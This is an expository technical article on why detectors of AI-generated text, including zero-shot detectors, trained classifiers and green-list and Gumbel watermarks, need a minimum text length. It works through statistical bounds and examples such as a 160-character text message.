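# Detection limits for AI-generated text at short lengths

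## What detectors measure, and how short short text is

A detector of AI-generated text is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small unit at a time, and detectors look for statistical traces of how the model chose those units. Most research on detection deals with long passages such as news articles, scientific papers and student essays, as Macko, Kopal and colleagues noted in *MultiSocial* (2024), but much of what people write to each other is far shorter.

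Take this text message:

> Hi Annie, my train is running late, so I should be there around 7:20. Could you grab us a table and order me the soup? Sorry about this, I'll make it up to you!

The message is 160 characters long, the most that a single SMS can hold. Either a person or a phone's writing assistant could have written it, and most of the words give a detector that sees only the text little evidence of which. After "I'll make it up to", nearly every writer, human or machine, puts "you". But the writer could have chosen "salad" instead of "soup", or "get" instead of "grab". Any evidence about the author has to come from choices like these, and the message contains perhaps a couple of dozen of them.

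Language models read and write in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* also puts a token at about four characters, and equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 words. At four characters per token, the message to Annie is about 40 tokens long.

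### Three kinds of detector

A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the provider's software planted while the model was writing. The software uses a secret key to shift the choice of tokens slightly, and the detector uses the same key to check for that shift. In one common design, the green-list watermark, the software uses the key to label a changing part of the vocabulary "green" before each token and makes green tokens more likely, and the detector counts them. Only someone with the key can run the test, in practice the provider and anyone it gives access. A large advantage of using a key is that nobody has to estimate from samples of human writing how often a green-list test will wrongly flag human text. As Janga and Zhan (2026) point out in *How Short Is Too Short?*, theory gives that rate.

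A zero-shot detector needs no watermark and no training examples. It runs the passage through a language model and records the probability the model gives each token, on the principle that machine text keeps closer to the likely choices than human text does. Binoculars, a well-known zero-shot detector, compares the probabilities from two related models. Anyone with a downloadable model and a suitable graphics card can run such a test. Janga and Zhan used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a pair of Falcon models with seven billion parameters each. The scoring model need not be the one that wrote the text, which is useful because the person checking a suspicious message seldom knows which model, if any, wrote it.

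A trained classifier learns to tell human from machine text using labelled examples. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, producing 263,594 pairs of real and generated messages. They trained classifiers on part of this data and publicly released one of them. Running a classifier takes little compute. The training set is the weak point, because the classifier learns the habits of particular models and platforms along with general differences between human and machine text. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier because it could not reliably distinguish human from machine text.

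Unlike the other two kinds of detector, watermark detectors test whether a text carries one provider's mark, though people often take the result as a verdict on whether any AI wrote it. When Janga and Zhan applied a green-list test to unwatermarked machine text, it flagged that text no more often than it flagged human writing, at any length. If a watermark test on the message to Annie finds nothing, the message may have been written by a person, another company's model, or a model with no watermark. It may also carry the mark but be too short to show it. A person may also have composed a message that tests positive, for example by writing it in Polish and having a watermarked model translate it.

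Zero-shot detectors and classifiers are designed to detect authorship, but authorship can be ambiguous too. Janga and Zhan define "human" text as written with no help from a model and "machine" text as sampled from a model in response to a prompt. A message that a person drafted and a model tidied up fits neither definition, and their guarantees do not cover it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

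Every kind of detector reduces a passage to a single number, the score, and flags the text as AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. The true-positive rate, also called power, is the share of AI-generated texts that it correctly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

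Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can be misleading. The invented counts below are for a detector tested on 1,000 human and 1,000 AI messages, with the threshold loosened with each row.

| Threshold | Human messages flagged, of 1,000 | Machine messages flagged, of 1,000 |
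|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 10 | 130 |
| Strict | 50 | 330 |
| Moderate | 100 | 470 |
| Loose | 200 | 660 |
| Very loose | 500 | 900 |

These counts give an AUROC of about 0.8, which means that if the detector is given one human message and one machine message, it scores the machine message higher about four times in five. At a false-positive rate of 1% (the top row), it catches only 13% of the machine messages. The AUROC is much more flattering because it covers every possible threshold, including some that nobody would deploy because they would wrongly flag half of all human writers. Even at a 1% rate, a platform that checks a million human posts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

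Real detectors show the same gap. Macko and colleagues tested 17 of them on social-media texts in 22 languages. They reported the AUROC and also the macro F1 (a combined accuracy score from 0 to 1) at a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts. Two zero-shot detectors, S5 and Fast-DetectGPT, had the same AUROC of 0.742, but one had a macro F1 of 0.25 and the other 0.36. The best classifier, which Macko and colleagues had trained on texts from the same collection, had an AUROC of 0.977 and a macro F1 of 0.87.

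An AUROC also depends on the texts used to measure it. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained a classifier on the *MultiSocial* data. Its AUROC was 0.974 on that collection but only 0.582 on tweets from real bot accounts, which had revealed themselves by posting chatbot boilerplate.

### How many tokens people write

Some formats limit the length of a message. One SMS carries 140 bytes, or 160 Latin characters, according to *Language Models for Handwritten Short Message Services* (2009). The limit's designer thought that was enough for most thoughts, according to *Creating a Live, Public Short Message Service Corpus* (Chen and Kan, 2011). Twitter, now X, doubled its limit to 280 characters in 2017, and the similar network Bluesky allows 300, according to *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024). The EU's 2026 Code of Practice exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. That is about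 150 English words or 800 characters, the length of five full text messages or nearly three full posts on X.

People seldom use the full length a platform allows. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2020), in *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit*, studied a 1% sample of all tweets from 2017 to 2019. The most common length was 25 to 30 characters, about seven tokens, and doubling the limit did not change it. By the end of the period, only 1.5% of tweets came within five characters of the new limit. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022) reports the same peak across languages. On Bluesky, most posts in *PolitiSky24* (2025), a political dataset, have fewer than 60 words, though the platform's limit hardly allows more.

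Private messages are short as well. *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016) measured the length of messages on a dating app, and Chen and Kan cite a collection of 11,067 text messages and note that an SMS is more likely than a tweet to be a single word. *YTCommentVerse* (Dutta and Khan, 2025) collected 32 million YouTube comments, about a fifth of them in English, and *Making "fetch" happen* (2018) counted the words in 1.6 billion Reddit comments. The largest counts for reviews come from *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), with 13.8 million on the business-review site Trustpilot, and *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024), with 571.5 million on Amazon. The table gives all of these lengths in tokens, converted at four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, except for Amazon, where Hou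 and colleagues counted tokens directly.

| Text | Length | Tokens, roughly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tweet | 25–30 characters | 7 | Gligorić and colleagues |
| Dating-app message, average | 58.7 characters | 15 | *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* |
| Text message, average | 17.2 words | 23 | Chen and Kan |
| YouTube comment, average in the wordiest category | 111.7 characters | 28 | Dutta and Khan |
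| Full SMS | 160 characters | 40 | *Language Models for Handwritten Short Message Services* |
| Trustpilot review, average | 33.2 words | 44 | Lerman and colleagues |
| Reddit comment, average | 35 words | 46 | *Making "fetch" happen* |
| Amazon review, average | not given | 53 | Hou and colleagues |
| Full post on X | 280 characters | 70 | Gligorić and colleagues |
| Full post on Bluesky | 300 characters | 75 | *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* |

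Averages overstate the length of a typical message because a few very long texts pull them up. Among the Amazon reviews of phones and accessories in *Personalized Review Ranking for Improving Shopper's Decision Making* (2020), the average is 492 characters but the median is 248, about 62 tokens. Three-quarters of the reviews are under 532 characters, or 133 tokens. The reviews come from keen reviewers who each wrote at least five.

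Online comments and reviews have also been getting shorter, which makes detection harder. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (Di Marco, Loru and colleagues, 2024) tracked some 300 million English comments on eight platforms over about three decades and found that comments became shorter on almost every platform. Reviews in the 2013 edition of the Amazon collection average 170 tokens, more than three times the 2023 average.

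All these conversions are for English. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. With the tokenizer of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, an English word takes 1.3 tokens on average, a French word 1.5 and a German word 1.7. At those rates, 200 tokens hold about 154 English words or 118 German ones. Czech and Polish take 2.2 to 3.7 tokens per word, depending on the tokenizer. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier work in which token counts varied between languages by factors of 2 to 15.

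Character limits also depend on the script. An SMS in Chinese holds 70 characters instead of 160, and X counts each Chinese, Japanese or Korean character as two. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, uses about 0.67 tokens per Chinese character, so a full Chinese SMS is about 47 tokens, close to the English figure.

Token counts depend heavily on the tokenizer. On Gubler's figures, a full SMS in Hindi would be roughly 110 tokens for GPT-2 and 20 for Google's Gemma 3. The extra tokens add little evidence, because once GPT-2 has produced the first fragments of a word, the remaining ones are nearly determined. Gubler also warns against comparing such figures directly between languages, since words differ in length and characters take up different numbers of bytes. A token count is therefore a fair guide to the amount of evidence only when comparing texts in the same language with the same tokenizer.

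### Why more tokens help

Trying to identify a biased coin shows why length matters so much. Suppose an observer who sees only the tosses must say whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The biased coin averages six heads in ten tosses, but a fair coin gives at least six heads over a third of the time, so ten tosses are very weak evidence of which coin is in use.

Suppose the observer may wrongly call a fair coin biased at most once in 100 trials. With 40 tosses, one for each token of the message to Annie, the observer needs at least 28 heads to call a coin biased, and the biased coin reaches that threshold in only 13 trials out of 100. With 200 tosses, the threshold is 117 heads, and the biased coin reaches it in about 69 trials out of 100. The bias is no stronger, but lucky and unlucky runs increasingly cancel out over a long series, while the bias keeps favoring heads.

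A green-list detector works almost exactly like a test for a biased coin, counting green tokens instead of heads. A zero-shot detector does something close to this when it averages the scores of single tokens. In Janga and Zhan's tests, Binoculars caught 10.5% of ten-token machine-generated passages and 59% of 200-token ones at a 5% false-positive rate.

Tokens provide weaker evidence than coin tosses, though. Anyone could predict the "you" that ends the message to Annie, so it provides almost no evidence. Neighbouring tokens also depend on each other, so the second of two often repeats part of the evidence from the first. In a simulation by Janga and Zhan with moderate dependence of this kind, 200 tokens provided about as much evidence as 108 independent ones.

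## Why any detector needs a minimum length

Nobody knows exactly how human and machine writing differ, but mathematicians can calculate how well the best possible detector would do for a difference of a given size. Their results set a minimum text length that any detector needs, although two groups of researchers drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same mathematics.

### How far apart the two kinds of text are

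The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much a person and a model differ in their chances of writing each possible message of a given length, such as 40 tokens. For any set of messages, such as all those that contain "soup", we can compare the chance that a machine's message belongs to the set with the chance that a person's does. The TV is the largest gap between these two chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if the person and the model are equally likely to write each message, and 1 if no message could come from both. For one toss of the fair coin and one of the 60% coin described earlier, "heads" gives the largest gap, so the TV is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

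A detector also picks out a set of messages, the ones it flags. The gap between its true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR) therefore cannot exceed the TV:

> TPR ≤ FPR + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC. As the threshold loosens, both rates rise and trace out a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. The curve can never go above FPR + TV, or above 1. The area under that ceiling is the limit:

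> AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

At a distance of 0.1, a detector that is allowed to flag 1% of human messages can catch at most 11% of machine messages, however much data and computing power its makers have. Most pairs of distributions allow less. To reach the AUROC limit, a detector has to achieve the maximum catch rate set by this distance at every threshold, and usually it can do so only at one. With a single coin toss, for example, the best AUROC is 0.55, below the limit of 0.595.

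The TV distance also depends on which machine text the detector has to recognise. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) treats machine text as a mixture from many models, which suits a checker who does not know which model to suspect. The TV between human text and the mixture is at most the average of the TVs for the separate models, and it can be much smaller if the models' text differs from human text in different directions.

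### The impossibility argument and the reply

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that reliable detection becomes impossible as language models improve. If models write more and more like people, the total variation distance (TV) between model and human text shrinks towards 0, and the highest possible AUROC falls towards 0.5. They proved the inequality that limits AUROC for a given TV, but their conclusion also assumes that the TV is small for the texts a detector has to judge.

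Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small distance grows as evidence accumulates. Their motivating example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. One post may be weak evidence of who runs the account, but an investigator can collect hundreds. The relevant distance is then between whole collections of human posts and whole collections of machine posts. The TV between the two coins likewise grows from 0.1 for one toss to about 0.47 for 40 tosses and about 0.85 for 200.

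If the TV for one text is δ, there is a set of texts for which the probability of falling into it is δ higher for a machine text than for a human text. The proof uses a detector that counts how many of the n texts fall into this set and puts its threshold halfway between the counts expected for human and machine texts. The Chernoff bound limits the probability of each kind of error to at most exp(−nδ²/2), so the TV for the collection is at least 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2), which approaches 1 as n grows.

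A number of texts proportional to 1/δ² is therefore enough. For a TV of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.99, the formula in the proof gives about 530 texts. This is somewhat too few to guarantee that AUROC, because Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the best detector always reaches the AUROC limit. Without this assumption, the same argument gives about 920 texts.

The reply assumes that the two distributions differ at least slightly, which is easy to accept. It also assumes that the texts are independent of one another and all come from the same source, so it does not apply to an account whose owner writes some posts and generates others. The best detector, a likelihood-ratio test, requires the probability that a person would write each text and the probability that the machine would generate it. Nobody has the human probabilities, so real detectors need more text than the theorem suggests.

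Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the best possible AUROC from word sequences in news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. The estimate rose from 58% for single words to 97% for sequences of six. Some of this rise is probably an artefact, because most six-word sequences occur only once in samples of 500 passages, so even two samples of human writing would look very different.

A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), calls the impossibility conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the number of texts and their length. That is a fair criticism of the conclusion, but the inequality holds for texts of any length as long as the total variation distance is calculated for texts of that length. The two theorems are compatible because they describe different amounts of evidence.

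The reply barely helps with a single short message. If n counts whole texts, then n is 1 and the original limit applies unchanged. Chakraborty and colleagues also let n count sentences, and the message to Annie about the late train has three. Suppose each sentence has a TV of 0.1 and, generously, that the sentences are independent. The combined TV of independent pieces is never more than the sum of their separate TVs, so the message has a TV of at most 0.3. That caps the AUROC at 0.755 and the true-positive rate at 31% when the false-positive rate is 1%.

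Sentences in one message are not independent anyway, since all three of these are about the same dinner. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a second theorem for dependent samples, which groups them into blocks, such as topics, that are independent of each other. When all the sentences belong to the same block, the proof works only if their dependence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below about half the TV. With a TV of 0.1, dependence above roughly 0.05 is too high, and adding more sentences on the same topic does not help. Sadasivan and colleagues raised the same difficulty in their answer to the reply, arguing that samples from one source are seldom independent and often few.

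### The length an averaging detector needs

The total variation distance (TV) limits a detector's performance but doesn't give the number of tokens a practical detector needs. To find that number, Janga and Zhan considered a detector that averages the scores of single tokens, and they assumed that these averages follow a normal distribution.

Human tokens have an average score of μ₀ and machine tokens a higher average, μ₁. The difference, μ₁ − μ₀, is the per-token separation. Individual scores vary around these averages with standard deviations σ₀ for human tokens and σ₁ for machine tokens. Averaging over n independent tokens divides the standard deviation by √n. Tokens in real text carry overlapping evidence, so n of them are equivalent to only ρn independent tokens, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The average score of a passage therefore has a standard deviation of σ₀/√(ρn) for human text and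 σ₁/√(ρn) for machine text.

To hold the false-positive rate at its target, the detector's operator puts the threshold a certain number of standard deviations above the human average. This number, z(FPR), is 2.33 for a rate of 1%, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. For the detector to reach its target power, the machine average has to be z(power) standard deviations above the threshold, which is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The separation must be large enough to cover both distances:

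> μ₁ − μ₀ ≥ (z(FPR)·σ₀ + z(power)·σ₁) / √(ρn)

Solving for n gives the minimum length:

> n* = (1/ρ) · ((z(FPR)·σ₀ + z(power)·σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

In Janga and Zhan's worked example, the separation is 0.25, both standard deviations are 1, ρ is 0.54, and the detector should catch 80% of machine text at a false-positive rate of 1%. The normal quantiles for these two targets, 0.84 and 2.33, add up to 3.17. Dividing that by 0.25 and squaring the result gives about 161 independent tokens. Dividing by ρ raises the requirement to 298 tokens, more than seven full text messages. In a simulation built on the same assumptions, 300 tokens was the shortest length tested at which power reached 80%.

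Because the formula squares the separation, halving the separation quadruples the minimum length. The table gives the minimum length for other separations and false-positive rates, with everything else as in the example.

| False-positive rate | Separation 0.125 | Separation 0.25 | Separation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 733 tokens | 184 tokens | 46 tokens |
| 1% | 1,190 tokens | 298 tokens | 75 tokens |
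| 0.1% | 1,833 tokens | 459 tokens | 115 tokens |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the required text length by about half, a small increase compared with the one a weaker signal requires. Moving the threshold cannot make up for a small separation, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. At 40 tokens, the length of the message to Annie, the detector in the example would catch about 12% of machine messages at a 1% false-positive rate. To catch 80%, it would need a separation of 0.68 instead of 0.25.

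### The length that even the best detector needs

A detector might use the same tokens better than an average does, and the likelihood-ratio test makes the best possible use of them. For each token, it divides the probability that the machine would write it, given the preceding text, by the probability that a person would. It then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. A token that the machine and a person would choose with equal probability adds nothing to the sum. In machine text, the average logarithm per token is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

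If the power stays fixed, the lowest achievable false-positive rate shrinks roughly like exp(−nD) as the text grows. The length required is therefore of the order of

> n ≈ ln(1/FPR) / D

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, showed the corresponding result with the two error rates swapped. With the false-positive rate held fixed, the share of machine text a detector misses falls exponentially with text length, at a rate equal to the relative entropy averaged over human text instead of machine text.

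In the worked example, if the scores are normally distributed, D is 0.25²/2, or about 0.031 nats per token. For a 1% false-positive rate and independent tokens, the approximation gives 147 tokens, close to the 161 from the averaging formula. The two results are close partly by luck, because the approximation ignores power. For 50% power, the same detector would need only 87 independent tokens. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) caution in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that such formulas, derived for unlimited data, offer no concrete guarantee for finite samples.

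There is also an exact minimum that holds at every length. Turning a text into a verdict of "human" or "machine" cannot increase the relative entropy, so the text must contain at least as much of it as the verdict does. For a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a verdict contains 0.8·ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.99), or about 3.19 nats. Hence:

> n ≥ 3.19 / D

At 0.031 nats per token, no detector can reach these rates with fewer than 102 tokens. A 40-token message would need at least 0.08 nats per token. These limits hold even if the tokens are not independent, because D already accounts for the preceding text.

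In the example, averaging the scores is the best test if the tokens are independent. The scores are normally distributed with equal spread, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio increases linearly with the score, and averaging either one works equally well. Averaging does worse when the useful difference is not in the mean. If a model's word choices were as predictable as a person's on average, but their predictability varied less, the separation would be zero and an averaging detector would fail at any length. A likelihood-ratio test could still detect the smaller variation.

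Rare giveaways change the required length far more. Pensia and colleagues discuss a case in which some outcome never occurs under one distribution and occurs with a small probability under the other. Suppose a model writes a certain phrase at 1% of positions, independently, and people never write it. One occurrence then proves that a text is machine-written, and 161 positions are enough to detect 80% of machine texts with no false positives. The total variation distance (TV) per position is only 0.01. A fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time have the same TV per toss, but distinguishing them with the same power would take about 25,000 tosses, even allowing a 1% false-positive rate.

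A detector also needs more text when the distinguishing feature is one that only people produce. Suppose people make a certain slip at 1% of positions and the model never does. A detector can then flag only texts without the slip, and texts must be at least 459 positions long before it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human ones. Detectors of short text would therefore gain most from phrases that machines use and people never do, such as leftover chatbot boilerplate. But such phrases are easy to delete, and they are rare in messages that someone has read before sending.

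### How well the assumptions hold

The value of ρ in the worked example, 0.54, comes from a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring token scores that fades with distance. If the correlation were 0.5, ρ would fall to 0.33 and the minimum length would rise from 298 to 482 tokens. Varshney and colleagues treat independent tokens as the easy case for a detector, which is right for a detector that averages positively correlated scores. For other detectors, dependence between tokens can help. If a model and a person used the same words equally often but in a different order, the dependence would be the evidence.

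Dependence also raises doubts about the normal curve. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) justifies the curve with a version of the central limit theorem for sequences in which each item depends on earlier ones. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a related result, that the average log-probability of a long text from a language model settles at a value fixed by the entropy of the model's choices. These theorems describe what happens as texts become long, and ten or forty tokens may be too few. Even at 200 tokens the fit can be poor. When Janga and Zhan fitted a normal curve to Binoculars scores and set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, the actual rate was between 1.1% and 3.2%, depending on the length.

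A more serious problem is that the separation may shrink in short messages. In the minimum-length formula, it is the same at every length. Janga and Zhan checked this with a detector that averages the log-probability GPT-2 gives each token. At 200 tokens, human passages averaged −3.46 and machine passages −3.00, a separation of 0.46. At ten tokens, the averages were −5.48 and −5.35, a separation of 0.13. This is probably because a model has little context for predicting the first few words of a passage, so it gives them low probabilities whoever wrote them.

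The calculated minimum length depends heavily on the length of the passages used to measure the separation. For 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate, it is about 1,100 tokens using the 200-token measurements and about 6,000 using the ten-token measurements. Neither figure is a reliable prediction, since the separation would keep changing as the text grew. But anyone who measures the separation on long passages and applies it to text messages will overestimate how well the detector works on them. This does not affect all detectors equally, and the average Binoculars score for human text was the same at every length.

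Machine text can also contain stretches that are no different from human text. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found some sentences shared by human and machine writing in each of four datasets, typically stock phrases such as "Thank you for your letter". If a proportion α of a machine text consists of such stretches, the main term in their formula for the required length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². The averaging formula gives the same factor, because these stretches multiply the average separation by 1 − α. If 30% of the text is stock phrases, the worked example needs about 607 tokens instead of 298. Greetings, thanks and apologies take up a large part of many short messages, so α may well be higher there than in an essay.

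Varshney and colleagues connected detection to cross-entropy, a model's average surprise at human text, which developers minimise in training. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of human language, which is fixed, plus the relative entropy between human and model text. Every improvement in future models' predictions therefore lowers the relative entropy and leaves detectors less evidence. If the relative entropy per token halves, the minimum length doubles.

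*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) describes detection as transient, lasting only until models match human writing closely enough. The mathematics is sound, because Pinsker's inequality limits the TV for a text of n tokens to at most √(nD/2), which vanishes along with D. Whether models will get that close is much less certain. The same paper cites work on structural limits that keep language models from reproducing human text exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues add that human writing is extremely diverse, and that people often want a model to write differently from them, for example to improve their English.

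Their second point seems the stronger one for current chatbots. After training a model to predict human text, developers train it to be helpful and polite, which can move its style away from the average person's. The TV estimates by Sadasivan and colleagues date from the era of GPT-2, so they cannot show how close today's chatbots come to human writing. The theory does not determine whether the distance will reach zero, but while it is small, short texts will be the first to become undetectable.

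Both sides of the argument also assume that a text is written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) adds a third category for text that mixes the two, so a detector has to distinguish three kinds of text using the same few tokens.

### Why a watermark can escape the limit

These results do not rule out a provider making its own text detectable. The total variation distance between human and machine writing limits a detector that has only the text. A watermark detector also has the secret key, which human text matches only by chance.

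The Gumbel watermark picks each token with random numbers generated from a secret key and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Without the key, a single watermarked message is as hard to distinguish from human writing as an unwatermarked one. The key holder could find the watermark even if the model wrote exactly like people, which would defeat every zero-shot detector and trained classifier. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend watermarks to reduce the number of samples a detector needs.

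The inequality TPR ≤ FPR + TV still applies to a watermark detector, but TV is now the distance between human text and watermarked text when each is paired with the key. That distance depends on how many tokens the message has and how freely the model could choose each one.

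## How much text a watermark needs in theory

The amount of text needed to detect a watermark depends on how much evidence the detector gets from each token the model was free to choose. That amount differs between the green-list and Gumbel watermarks.

### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list watermark. Before each new token, the provider's software takes three steps:

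1. It feeds the previous token and the secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses this number to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, for example of equal size.
3. It adds a fixed boost to the model's raw score for every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. A boost of 2 multiplies the odds of green against red by e², or about 7.4.

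The detector does not need the language model. It repeats the first two steps for every token in the text and counts the green ones. Someone who writes without the key hits a green token about half the time. If a text has n tokens and a share g of them is green, the detector calculates

> z = 2(g − 0.5)√n

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected in human text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with a z-score above 4, a threshold that about three in 100,000 human texts should exceed.

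| Green share g | Tokens for an average z of 4 | Tokens to catch 80% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 142 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 582 |

The lengths in the last column are longer because about half of watermarked texts have fewer green tokens than the average. At 40 tokens, the length of the message to Annie, a text needs 33 green tokens to reach a z of 4. A platform willing to flag 1% of human messages could lower the threshold to 28 green tokens, the same as the threshold for heads in 40 coin tosses.

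Even a perfect watermark cannot be detected reliably below a certain length. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and every token in a watermarked text is green. A person writing without the key has a 1/2ⁿ chance of producing n green tokens in a row, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 tokens and 1 in 131,072 for 17. A false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore requires at least 17 tokens, more than twice the length of the most common tweet. A 1% rate requires only seven. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the minimum for 1 in 100,000 drops to nine tokens, but the software then has to bias the model more strongly toward green tokens.

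These counts include only tokens that the detector can score. The list for the first token of a message depends on the last token of the prompt, which the detector normally does not have, so a real message needs at least one more token.

The share of green tokens in a watermarked text depends on how many plausible tokens there are at each step. With half the vocabulary green and a boost of 2, a model that gives thousands of tokens equal probability picks a green one 88% of the time. If the probability is split evenly between two tokens, such as "soup" and "salad", the boost matters only when one is green and the other red, which happens half the time, so the average green share is 69%. If only one token is possible, the share is 50%, the same as in human writing.

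Suppose the message to Annie contains 24 even choices between two tokens, and its other 16 tokens are fixed. The software would produce about 25 green tokens on average, three short of the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would catch about 17% of such messages.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure a model's freedom to choose among tokens with spike entropy, the sum of p/(1 + cp) over all possible tokens, where p is a token's probability and c is a constant set by the boost and the size of the green list. The sum is small when one token dominates. They proved that the expected number of green tokens has a lower bound proportional to the average spike entropy. For 200-token continuations of news articles, written by a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the lower bound was 142 green tokens and the actual average was 159.5. At the actual share of green tokens, the average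 z reaches 4 after about 45 tokens, half the length implied by the lower bound.

The watermark was weakest where the model had few likely choices for the next word. In one continuation, the model repeated a football player's remarks from the original article word for word, and the z-score was −1.13.

### Drawing tokens with keyed random numbers

The Gumbel watermark comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022) while working at OpenAI. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and controls only the random draw. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, sets out the procedure, which again has three steps:

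1. The software hashes the secret key together with the last few tokens, for example three.
2. From the result it generates a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
3. It calculates U^(1/p) for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and writes the token with the highest result.

Say the model gives "soup" a probability of 60% and "salad" 40%, and the key produces 0.5 for "soup" and 0.7 for "salad". The software raises each word's number to the power of 1 divided by its probability, which gives 0.31 for "soup" and 0.41 for "salad", and writes "salad" because its result is higher. With a different key it might have chosen "soup", and over all possible keys it chooses "soup" exactly 60% of the time.

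Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a short proof that choosing the token with the highest U^(1/p) selects each token with its original probability p. The token with the highest U^(1/p) also has the lowest −ln(U)/p. If U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, −ln(U)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Each token's chance of having the shortest waiting time is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are the tokens' probabilities, which add up to 1, so this chance equals p.

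The detector uses the key to recompute U for each token in the text. In human text, the values of U are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In watermarked text, they tend to be close to 1, because a high U made the token more likely to be chosen. Aaronson's test gives each token a score of −ln(1 − U) and adds up the scores.

Human tokens score 1 on average. A watermarked token that the model chose with probability 1/2 scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 on average, and one chosen with probability 1/4 scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. A token that the model was certain to choose scores 1 on average, the same as a human token.

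The per-token separation is therefore 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens. A text made entirely of such choices needs about 50 tokens for 80% power at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with about 70 for the green-list watermark with a boost of 2. The Gumbel detector would catch about 26% of messages like the one to Annie, which has 24 choices. Both percentages are slightly too high because the calculations don't account for the opening tokens that the detector cannot score.

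### How the length grows as entropy falls

Entropy, written H and measured in nats, describes how much freedom the model has in choosing each token. It is the probability-weighted average of −ln(p) over the possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If one token is 98% certain and there is only one alternative, the entropy is about 0.1. If only one token is possible, the entropy is 0.

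Fernandez and colleagues proved that the average score of watermarked tokens exceeds 1 by at least 0.64 times the entropy. When the model has little freedom, the separation can thus be roughly as small as the entropy itself, and the required length depends on the square of the separation. This is how Aaronson's test comes to need a number of tokens of the order of

> log(1/δ) / H²

where δ is now the false-positive rate.

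Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, asked how well the best possible watermark could do without changing the model's probabilities. For the case where the next-token distribution is the same at every position, they proved that the optimal length is of the order of

> log(1/H) · log(1/δ) / H

At an entropy of 0.1, the factor 1/H² is 100 and the factor log(1/H)/H is about 23. The gap widens as the entropy falls, and at 0.01 the factors are 10,000 and about 460.

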